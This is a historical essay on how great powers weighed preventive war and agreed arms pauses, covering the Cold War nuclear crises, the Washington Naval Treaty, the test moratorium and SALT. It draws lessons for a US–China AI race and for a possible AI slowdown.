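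Cyberattacks could make a quick victory attractive again. The manoeuvre plans Lee studied relied on good intelligence, deception and attacks on the enemy's communications. A state that had secretly broken into its rival's military networks might hope to paralyse the rival's forces in the same way, and might fear losing this advantage once the rival repaired the networks. Lee's explanation of why diplomacy fails for states with such plans would also apply, because a rival that did not know about the weakness would offer too little. But paralysing conventional forces would not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation.

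AI also lacks the clear timetable that railways and battleships had. Moltke could count the years until 1917, and Japanese planners could estimate the size of the American fleet in 1944. Without a date for superintelligence, officials may find it harder to argue that they must attack now. Yet *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds in its model that less likely but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous, and a rival's superintelligence could be such a shift.

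A slower Russian build-up might have helped keep the peace in 1914. If Russia had planned to finish its programme in 1922, Moltke could not have argued so easily that Germany had only two or three years left. Bethmann might then have restrained Austria, as Germany had done in earlier crises. But if Germany had gone to war anyway, Russia would have been weaker, and so would France, which depended on a quick Russian attack in the east. A rising state that slows down alone risks being weaker if war comes anyway, though this risk is smaller if it has nuclear weapons that can survive an attack.

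## How did nuclear powers respond when a rival was about to gain an advantage?

On four occasions between 1945 and 1969, American and Soviet leaders considered using force to stop a rival's nuclear gains. At least one side already had nuclear weapons each time, so these episodes resemble the present contest over AI more than the crises of 1914 or 1941 do. None led to a great-power war, though the Cuban missile crisis came close.

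### The end of the American monopoly

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials knew this would not last. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Winston Churchill, then leading the opposition in Britain, privately urged a showdown with Moscow while the monopoly lasted. The military historian Gentile found that the idea of striking first became widespread among American planners, but their leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans thought their country should never attack first.

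The United States also tried to bargain. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. By then a quick American victory was already doubtful. In May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A year later the United States had nearly 300 bombs, while Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions.

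In early 1950 Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that drafted a new national strategy, NSC-68. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war had become much more likely since the autumn, when the Soviets tested an atomic bomb and the Communists won in China. His team forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. They considered preventive war but rejected it, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably would not make the Soviets surrender. They recommended a rapid military build-up instead.

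Some American officials raised the idea of preventive war in public, while others discussed it only in private. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department quickly disavowed the speech. Within days, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Truman said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

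Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* argues that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly common inside the U.S. government, and that the changing military balance affected policy even though nobody ordered an attack. American leaders were cautious in the winter of 1950, when they felt weak, but more willing to escalate by 1953, when the build-up had given them a large but temporary lead. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, Trachtenberg has since argued that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars believed.

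Eisenhower inherited this lead in January 1953. That summer, teams of officials argued for different strategies in an exercise called Project Solarium. Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953) records that one team assumed time could favour the West, because Soviet power would decline if the free world stayed strong. The team also warned that Soviet leaders would soon be able to inflict massive damage on American cities. Another team had to argue for pushing back Soviet control even at a substantial risk of general war. During the presentations, Eisenhower noted that global war as a defence of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms.

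In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote a letter about the cost of staying permanently ready for war, in which he wondered whether the United States might have to start the war itself. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate every principle on which the nation had been founded.

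By August 1954, Eisenhower was rejecting preventive war in public. Asked about calls for it in *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1954), he said the term could only mean a quick police action to avoid a later cataclysm. If several cities lay in ruins, he said, "that isn't preventive war; that is war." When asked whether his objections were only military, he said they were also moral and political, but he saw no use in going through them when the idea was already unthinkable. The basic security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled out preventive war and acts meant to provoke war.

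The United States went from near-complete safety to the prospect of losing its cities. Bargaining theory would suggest that such a large shift carried a high risk of war. But a declining state also needs a good chance of winning if it attacks now, and the United States rarely had both that and safety from retaliation. During its monopoly it had too few bombs to be confident of victory. By 1954 it had well over a thousand, but the Soviet Union had aircraft that could carry its own bombs to America, as the encyclopedia article *Arms Control* notes. The best moment for an attack was probably between 1951 and 1953. The United States spent those years fighting in Korea and enlarging its arsenal, and the larger arsenal allowed it to stay ahead without starting another war.

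### Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach American cities from its own territory, and the United States was about to deploy hundreds of new ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would need years to catch up by building long-range missiles, but he had plenty of shorter-range ones that could hit much of the United States from Cuba.

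In May 1962 Khrushchev's government approved a secret plan to install 40 missile launchers in Cuba, which would roughly double the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to respond to the American missiles in Turkey. Historians still argue about which motive mattered most. The Cubans suggested announcing the agreement, as the United States had done with its missiles in Turkey, but Khrushchev preferred to reveal the weapons in November, once they were ready.

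An American U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, before any of the missiles were ready to fire. On 16 October, President Kennedy's advisers discussed how much the missiles would change the nuclear balance. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles changed it substantially. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought they did not change it at all, because the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities and would still be devastated in return if it did.

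Kennedy mostly agreed with McNamara about the military balance, yet he still accepted a risk of war that he reportedly put at between one in three and one in two. He had warned in September that he would not tolerate Soviet missiles of this kind in Cuba. If he tolerated them now, he expected Khrushchev to press him next over West Berlin, which the West could not defend with conventional forces. He also faced congressional elections in November. His fear of being pushed around later resembles Fearon's account of declining states, except that Kennedy mainly expected to lose credibility.

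The Joint Chiefs wanted a large air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy leaned towards a strike at first, but the air force could not promise to destroy more than about 90 percent of the missiles it had found. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from reaching Cuba. This gave Khrushchev time to back down, but work on the missiles already there continued, and all the medium-range launchers were ready by the end of the crisis.

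On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and privately promised to withdraw the American missiles in Turkey within a few months. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so American aircraft and ships counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters. Each side could check the other's main concession within months, which made the bargain much easier to keep than a promise about how a state will behave once it is stronger.

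### American plans against China's bomb

Less than three months later, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Cuba and China's nuclear programme were the two issues most on the president's mind. Kennedy expected China to be a main antagonist from the late 1960s, and one adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed (Burr and Richelson, 2000).

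In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a tactical nuclear weapon. But they wrote in their covering letter that open force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union approved, because China might retaliate and the conflict might grow. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviets helped.

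So Kennedy approached Moscow about China's nuclear programme. On 10 June he had said in a speech that the United States "will never start a war", as Bacevich recalls in *Tailors to the Emperor*. Five weeks later he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

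Kennedy then discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He was wary of repeating the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

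Officials had discussed how to stop the Chinese bomb without carefully examining what it would change, until Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did so. In October 1963 he concluded that the bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could reach China with nuclear weapons but China could not reach the United States. He thought China wanted the bomb to deter attacks and would probably stay cautious. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes a passage saying that even long-range missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry".

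*Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability* (Jaeger and Weiner, 1963) warned that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict. George Rathjens, a government arms control expert, later argued that Johnson had underestimated the threat, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

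In April 1964 Johnson examined four ways to attack China's nuclear facilities: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China and an air drop of commandos from Taiwan. He expected an attack to delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Iraq later hid its own nuclear work after the Osirak raid. Johnson thought force might make sense if China attacked its neighbours first, but otherwise the threat did not justify the risks.

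Johnson also suspected, with good reason, that the United States had not found all the targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but no such reactor existed. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson had described that plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had begun producing suitable uranium that January. A raid on Baotou might have brought retaliation without stopping the bomb.

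On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than attacking alone and without provocation. Johnson, who was running for election as the candidate of peace, agreed. The advisers left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting and of approaching Moscow again. Bundy spoke to the Soviet ambassador ten days later, but the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as a certainty and showed little concern. China tested its bomb on 16 October, although in late August the CIA had expected no test before the end of the year.

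The worst American fears turned out to be exaggerated. After it had the bomb, China fought Soviet border troops in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. But Burr and Richelson point out that the bomb did not lead to an onslaught on China's neighbours, and they suggest that it may even have hastened better relations with Washington. American proposals to use force continued, and in 1965 navy officials suggested sinking China's first missile-launching submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

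### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Within five years the two superpowers had switched roles. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. A larger battle followed two weeks later. In August Soviet forces destroyed a Chinese patrol on the border of Xinjiang, far to the west.

Five days after that clash, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The diplomat suggested that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and might bring down Mao. Soviet officials also sounded out communist parties in Europe, and in September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB hinted in a London newspaper that the Soviet Union might attack. According to a Soviet diplomat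 who later defected, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear strike, but another senior officer warned that a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and might start an endless war.

China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and probably had a few dozen nuclear weapons, some of which could reach cities in the Soviet Far East. Its arsenal was no match for the Soviet Union's, but the Soviets would have had to find nearly all of those weapons to prevent retaliation. The United States refused to endorse a strike and said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the conflict grew into a major war.

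On 11 September the Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport and agreed to hold border talks and avoid further clashes. But Chinese leaders feared that the arrival of the Soviet negotiators in October might be cover for a surprise attack. Most of them left Beijing, and the army went on high alert. The talks began on 20 October and achieved little for years, but the fighting stopped.

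Burr and Richelson say it is still unclear whether Moscow meant its threat. If it was a bluff, it helped bring China into negotiations. The threat also pushed China towards the United States, whose president, Richard Nixon, visited China in 1972. The Soviet Union then faced two cooperating nuclear rivals.

### What made some of these shifts more dangerous

| Episode | Size of the feared shift | Was it secret? | Could the target retaliate? | Was a deal available? |
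|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1945–54 | Very large | Yes, until the first test | In Europe at first, later against American cities | No, after talks on international control failed |
| Cuba, 1962 | Modest militarily, larger politically | Yes, until discovered | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | Small for many years | Mostly | Only against Taiwan and American bases | Hardly, since China was determined to have a bomb |
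| Chinese arsenal, 1969 | Small and gradual | Partly | Yes, with a few nuclear weapons | Yes, over the border |

The Cuban missile crisis was the most dangerous, though the missiles changed the nuclear balance far less than the end of the American monopoly had. McNamara thought they did not matter militarily. The crisis was more dangerous because the Soviet deployment was secret, nearly complete and something Kennedy had promised not to allow.

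A rival's ability to retaliate also does not fully explain when nuclear powers held back. Before China had a bomb, the United States decided not to attack it, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain the choice. American leaders expected a raid to achieve too little and thought they could live with a weak nuclear rival. Leaders who feared China's AI could reason the same way only if they thought the United States would still be able to defend itself, which a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would by definition rule out.

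In two of these episodes, a government sought its main rival's consent to attack a third country, and the rival declined to help. No neutral superpower would be there to restrain an attack on the AI programme of China or the United States.

### Would slower change have been safer?

The Soviet Union's build-up of long-range missiles in the 1960s was probably safer than Khrushchev's attempt to put missiles in Cuba, even though it shifted the nuclear balance much further than he had hoped to in 1962. He tried to install the Cuban missiles secretly in a few months, while the build-up took seven years and was mostly in view. The Soviet Union went from a few dozen long-range missiles in 1962 to about a thousand in 1969, roughly as many as the United States had. The United States watched the build-up by satellite, and it caused no crisis comparable to the one over Cuba. By the end of 1969 the two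 countries were negotiating limits on their missiles.

But speed was not the only difference. The new missiles stood on Soviet territory, Kennedy had never promised to prevent them, and by the late 1960s American submarines gave the United States a very secure second-strike force. Leaders had also lived through the Cuban crisis and wanted to avoid another. The comparison therefore supports combining gradual change with visibility and secure forces, but it cannot show how much the slower pace mattered by itself.

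Time also helped during the crisis. American officials kept their discovery of the missiles secret for almost a week while they debated. Kennedy said in a television interview that December that he probably would not have chosen as prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. He was talking about the time he had to decide, which can be short even when technology changes slowly. But the coming shift in the military balance limited that time, because he wanted to act before the missiles were ready.

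The United States was adding missiles so quickly in the early 1960s that Khrushchev took the dangerous shortcut of placing Soviet missiles in Cuba rather than wait years to catch up. A Chinese government facing a rapidly growing American lead in AI might also take a dangerous shortcut, such as deploying an untested system in its armed forces, even if it never considered attacking American laboratories. Slower American progress would make such shortcuts less tempting.

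Slower change had mixed effects in the other cases. After the American nuclear monopoly ended, generals had years in which to propose preventive war, and some did so repeatedly. Eisenhower also had time to hear the arguments and reject them, and the United States had time to build more weapons. If the Soviet Union had suddenly become able to destroy American cities in 1950, the United States would have had less time to plan a preventive war, but there would probably have been more panic.

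China's programme took almost ten years from Mao's decision to the first test. That gave the United States several chances to attack, but it also gave Robert Johnson time to show that an attack was a poor idea. If the programme had lasted two more years, the question of an attack would have stayed open after the 1964 election, with American and Chinese forces closer to fighting over Vietnam. McNamara suggested in November 1964 that heavy bombing of North Vietnam might justify attacking China's nuclear sites too. A slower programme might therefore have been more dangerous, because an attack to stop the bomb would have remained possible for longer.

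Border clashes set off the 1969 crisis between China and the Soviet Union, and the pace of China's nuclear work was probably secondary. Soviet leaders might have threatened China's nuclear sites whether its arsenal was growing quickly or slowly. Slowing AI would likewise do little to prevent a clash over Taiwan that starts for reasons unrelated to AI.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present AI race with the nuclear race around 1960 and wants the United States and China to move quickly to détente and AI arms control. The nuclear precedent offers less hope of a quick agreement. American and Soviet diplomats discussed a test ban for years, including during the moratorium on testing, but the two countries signed a limited one only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had sobered both governments.

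### Was it luck?

The events of 27 October 1962 give good reason to doubt that nuclear deterrence guaranteed peace. A Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, on the orders of local commanders and without permission from Moscow. American officials had planned to retaliate for such an attack, but Kennedy decided to wait. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

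On the same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its exhausted captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, calmed him down. Other accounts describe less danger.

The invasion the Joint Chiefs wanted would have met a much stronger defence than they expected. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and almost 100 shorter-range nuclear warheads that the Americans knew little or nothing about. An invasion could therefore have become a nuclear war even though neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted one.

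Kennedy and probably Arkhipov prevented escalation by good judgement, so luck does not explain everything. But a different officer might have been on the submarine, and a different president might have ordered the air strike. Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that AI programmed to treat its opponents as rational actors might have made mistakes in the crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

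The peaceful outcomes of these four crises make a very high risk of war unlikely, but they don't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a 5 percent and a 40 percent risk of war per crisis are equally likely. The chance of four peaceful outcomes is 81 percent at the lower risk and 13 percent at the higher one, so the record should make that person about 86 percent confident in the lower figure. If the choice is between 5 and 15 percent, the same record raises confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 61 percent. Yet a 15 percent risk per crisis would mean an almost even chance of at least one war in four crises.

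The historical record is also subject to selection bias. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, far fewer people would be alive to study it, so survivors will usually look back on a record without such a war, however high the original risk was. Near misses are useful because they can reveal the danger even when the outcome was peaceful.

Some historians think scholars are far too confident about what kept the peace. According to the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, more than one prominent scholar believes that researchers already know all they need to about why there has been no thermonuclear war. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, replies that good historians accept uncertainty and are wary of general lessons, which disappoints people who want policy advice. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) adds that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories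 fully explain the most important American choices about nuclear weapons.

Governments also hide how close they came to attacking. In 1988 Bundy said that the discussions about China's nuclear sites were just talk, not serious planning. But the documents that Burr and Richelson used showed that officials had drawn up plans for air strikes and that Bundy himself had led the effort. *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that people tend to forget such episodes because they do not like to think of democracies planning to start wars. If so, there were probably more occasions for preventive war than the familiar list suggests. This could mean that governments commonly show restraint, or that the world avoided war by luck more often than anyone counted.

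If luck helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 peacefully, and each year of rivalry carries a similar chance of another such crisis, then an AI slowdown that prolongs the rivalry would mean relying on luck more often. But the yearly chance can change. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, because some of their messages had taken many hours to arrive during the crisis.

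## Did agreed pauses in earlier arms races reduce the danger of war?

If slowing AI prolongs the rivalry between the United States and China, it has to make each year of that rivalry safer to be worthwhile. Great powers hoped to make their rivalries safer when they tried to slow earlier arms races. Germany refused one of four well-known attempts, and the other three produced limits that lasted three to thirty years.

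| Attempt | Main terms | Who was ahead | Checks | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | No new battleships for a year | Britain | None | Germany refused |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Fixed ratios and a ten-year halt on battleships | Britain and the United States | Exchange of ship data | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired in 1936 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | No nuclear tests | United States | None agreed | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
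| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers and a cap on missile defences | United States in warheads, Soviet Union in launchers | Satellites | The freeze expired in 1977, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |

### The holiday that Germany refused

By 1912 Britain and Germany had spent several years racing to build dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that made older ones obsolete. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, planned to keep 60 percent more of them than Germany had. On 18 March he told Parliament that Germany would probably start three large warships in 1913 and that Britain would have to answer with five. He said Britain would build none that year if Germany did the same (Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13*). Britain would normally wait until Germany had started its ships before starting its own, so he proposed no treaty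 or inspections.

Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913, according to Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*. This time Britain would give up four ships in 1914 and Germany two. He made the offer a third time that October.

In ship numbers, the terms slightly favoured Germany. Britain planned to build 25 ships over six years and Germany 14. Without the ships of 1914, the totals would have been 21 and 12, so Britain's lead would have shrunk from 11 ships to 9, though the ratio would hardly have changed. A British member of Parliament complained that if Britain kept giving up two ships for each German one, it would lose its margin (Hansard (1913)).

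Some German newspapers saw Churchill's proposed pause as a trick to let British shipyards catch up on late work while German yards stood idle, according to the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913). British yards were behind, as Churchill himself had told Parliament. He also refused to count the battleships that Canada and Malaya might pay for, and he admitted that France, Russia, Austria and Italy would probably have to join.

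But Germany would probably have refused better terms too. Maurer (2014) shows that Kaiser Wilhelm and Admiral Tirpitz wanted a political understanding with Britain before they would discuss limits. They had built the fleet to make Britain treat Germany as an equal, and a pause would have left Britain comfortably ahead. The Kaiser replied that a naval holiday was possible only between allies. Tirpitz also worried that the offer would encourage German politicians who wanted to cut his budget. A Chinese government that is behind in AI could similarly object that a freeze would keep it behind.

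Churchill would not accept naval equality. The Spectator reported that he told Parliament that if another navy came close enough in strength to restrict British policy, this "would unquestionably lead to war".

Historians disagree about how serious Churchill was about a naval holiday. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda, while Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere. Maurer's evidence supports both readings. In May 1914 Churchill wrote that he did not expect an agreement, and he hoped to use the talks to defend naval spending at home. But he also wanted to discuss mutual inspections, which he thought would reduce spying and suspicion.

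A naval holiday, an agreed pause in building warships, would probably not have prevented the First World War. Bönker concludes that the naval race made Britain and Germany more hostile but did not cause the decision for war in 1914. The July crisis began in the Balkans, and Germany's generals were worried about Russian railways. A naval agreement might have helped Britain and Germany settle the crisis together, but it would not have addressed the generals' worry about the railways.

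### Battleships stopped, but cruisers and carriers did not

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race that none of them could easily afford. Japan's navy alone was taking about a third of the government's budget. The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). With a few exceptions, it barred them from starting new battleships until November 1931. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

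Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a naval limit of 60 percent of the American one because he reasoned that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without a strong base near Japan, the American fleet would have struggled to attack it. This clause probably did more for peace than the ratio, because it made an attack harder for either side. It also left the Philippines poorly defended when Japan invaded them in 1941.

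The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it started a new battleship or aircraft carrier, how large the ship was and when it was finished. A battleship was difficult to hide because it took about three years to build, but extra tonnage was easier to conceal, and some Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit by roughly a tenth.

The navies then competed in cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, so the navies began building cruisers as large as the rules allowed. In 1930, the powers had to negotiate limits on the number of cruisers.

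The treaty also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers. Each country could convert two of the large warships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, while Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan then started a carrier designed to be small enough to escape the treaty's limits, before the London treaty closed that loophole. Navies would have built carriers anyway as aircraft improved, but the treaty gave them a reason to convert large hulls they already had.

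### Did the treaty's end create a window?

Any signatory of the Washington treaty could leave at the end of 1936 if it gave two years' notice. Japan, whose officers had long resented its lower ratio, gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of talks on a new treaty in January 1936. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the remaining powers agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the Washington signatories stayed out. Japan did stay out, and in 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and was almost twice as heavy as the old treaty had allowed.

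The Washington treaty had kept the United States from using its much larger economy to outbuild Japan. While it lasted, Japan could count on having 60 percent of American battleship tonnage. Japan gave up that guarantee, and by 1941 its navy expected to have only 30 percent in 1944.

The end of a limit can therefore expose the weaker side to a larger power shift than it would have faced under the limit. However, the treaty's end only made this shift possible. Congress did not order the American expansion until 1940, after Germany had defeated France. The two years' notice also gave everyone time to prepare, and Japan did not attack until five years after the treaty expired.

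For about a decade, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 saved a great deal of money and made a naval war in the Pacific less likely. But it did not settle the rivalry over China, which later brought the United States and Japan into conflict. An AI treaty could likewise achieve its aims and still leave the dispute over Taiwan as dangerous as before.

### A pause in nuclear testing that nobody could check

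On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. An American series was about to start, and *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reports that President Eisenhower was furious about the timing. He went ahead with the American tests but agreed in August to a moratorium beginning on 31 October. His science adviser thought a halt would preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons, while the Defense Department thought it would harm the United States.

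Both sides rushed to test before the pause began. Eisenhower had enlarged the American test series that summer in case he later agreed to stop. The Soviet Union conducted 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, after the pause should have started. Eisenhower ignored the November tests. An agreement to limit AI might likewise set off a rush to finish large training runs before it took effect.

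The two sides planned to use the pause to negotiate a permanent ban. But the last American tests suggested that instruments could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, larger than the Hiroshima bomb. Experts had hoped for a threshold of 5 kilotons. The Americans therefore wanted many inspections on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev later refused to accept more than three a year. After 1959 the moratorium continued only because each side chose not to test. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

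American intelligence agencies thought in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated on the nuclear testing pause, because exposure would have been too embarrassing. Even so, the lack of inspections wore down American support for the pause. One White House official wrote in May that the growing risk of secret Soviet tests was a greater danger than what the United States lost by not testing. Eisenhower had himself approved some tiny nuclear experiments, each with a yield of less than a pound of TNT.

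By the summer of 1961 both governments were preparing to abandon the moratorium. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in June, much of it about Berlin, President Kennedy wanted to end the talks in a way that put the blame on Moscow. His defence secretary recommended getting ready to test. On 30 August, seventeen days after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and conducted more than 40 tests in two months, including the largest human-made explosion in history.

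In his March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), Kennedy said the Soviet Union had secretly prepared these tests for many months. The United States began underground tests within two weeks, but they were hurried and of little scientific use. It was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. This delay is a rough measure of what the Soviet Union gained by preparing in secret.

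Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not made the Soviet Union superior, but that another series without a Western reply might "encourage aggressive designs". He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He also said the United States could not have stayed ready to test, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

This would be less of a problem for AI, because labs would still use their chips and engineers to run existing models during a pause. The American labs restarted quickly after their pause in July 2026. A state that broke an agreement would therefore gain less time over its rival than the Soviet Union did, but either side could also end the agreement more easily.

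The nuclear test moratorium did little to reduce the risk of war over Berlin. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city in October 1961 while the Soviet tests continued. The tests made the crisis more frightening, but the dispute over Berlin contributed more to the end of the moratorium than the reverse.

In January 1963 Kennedy postponed some underground tests to help the negotiations, but repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached a narrower but lasting agreement, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from a distance. Because the agreement left out underground tests, they no longer had to agree on inspections. The ban greatly reduced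 radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

### Missiles counted, warheads not

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The United States accepted the lower number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. The two countries lowered that limit to 100 two years later.

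Both sides used satellites to check compliance by counting missile silos and photographing submarines under construction. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide their missiles, and they set up a commission to discuss suspicious activity. Using satellites avoided the argument over inspections that had defeated the test ban talks, but satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile.

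SALT I did not limit warheads, and their number grew quickly. The American total on long-range weapons rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to more than 9,000 by 1980, and the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to at least 6,000. The agreement left warheads out partly because they were hard to count. A ban on testing missiles with several warheads would have been easier to check, but the United States was ahead and did not want to give up its advantage.

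Missiles with several warheads make striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fired everything could destroy only 500 enemy missiles and would have none left. With three warheads on each, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Each side would then have more reason to fear a surprise attack, even if neither had added any missiles.

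The imagined "window of vulnerability" of the late 1970s was the fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy American missiles in their silos, after the Soviet Union had put multiple warheads on its large missiles. SALT I did not create this technology, but it limited launchers at a time when warheads had begun to matter more. In this respect the agreement failed to make the arms race safer, though the actual danger was much lower than the vulnerability of the silos suggests, because submarines could survive an attack.

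The case that the ABM Treaty reduced the risk of war is stronger. Because each side had almost no missile defences, both could be confident that any of their missiles that survived an attack would reach their targets. Each therefore had less to gain by striking first and less need to build extra missiles to overcome the other's defences. But neither agreement prevented crises. In October 1973, seventeen months after the signing, the United States put its forces on higher alert because it feared that Soviet troops might intervene in the Middle East.

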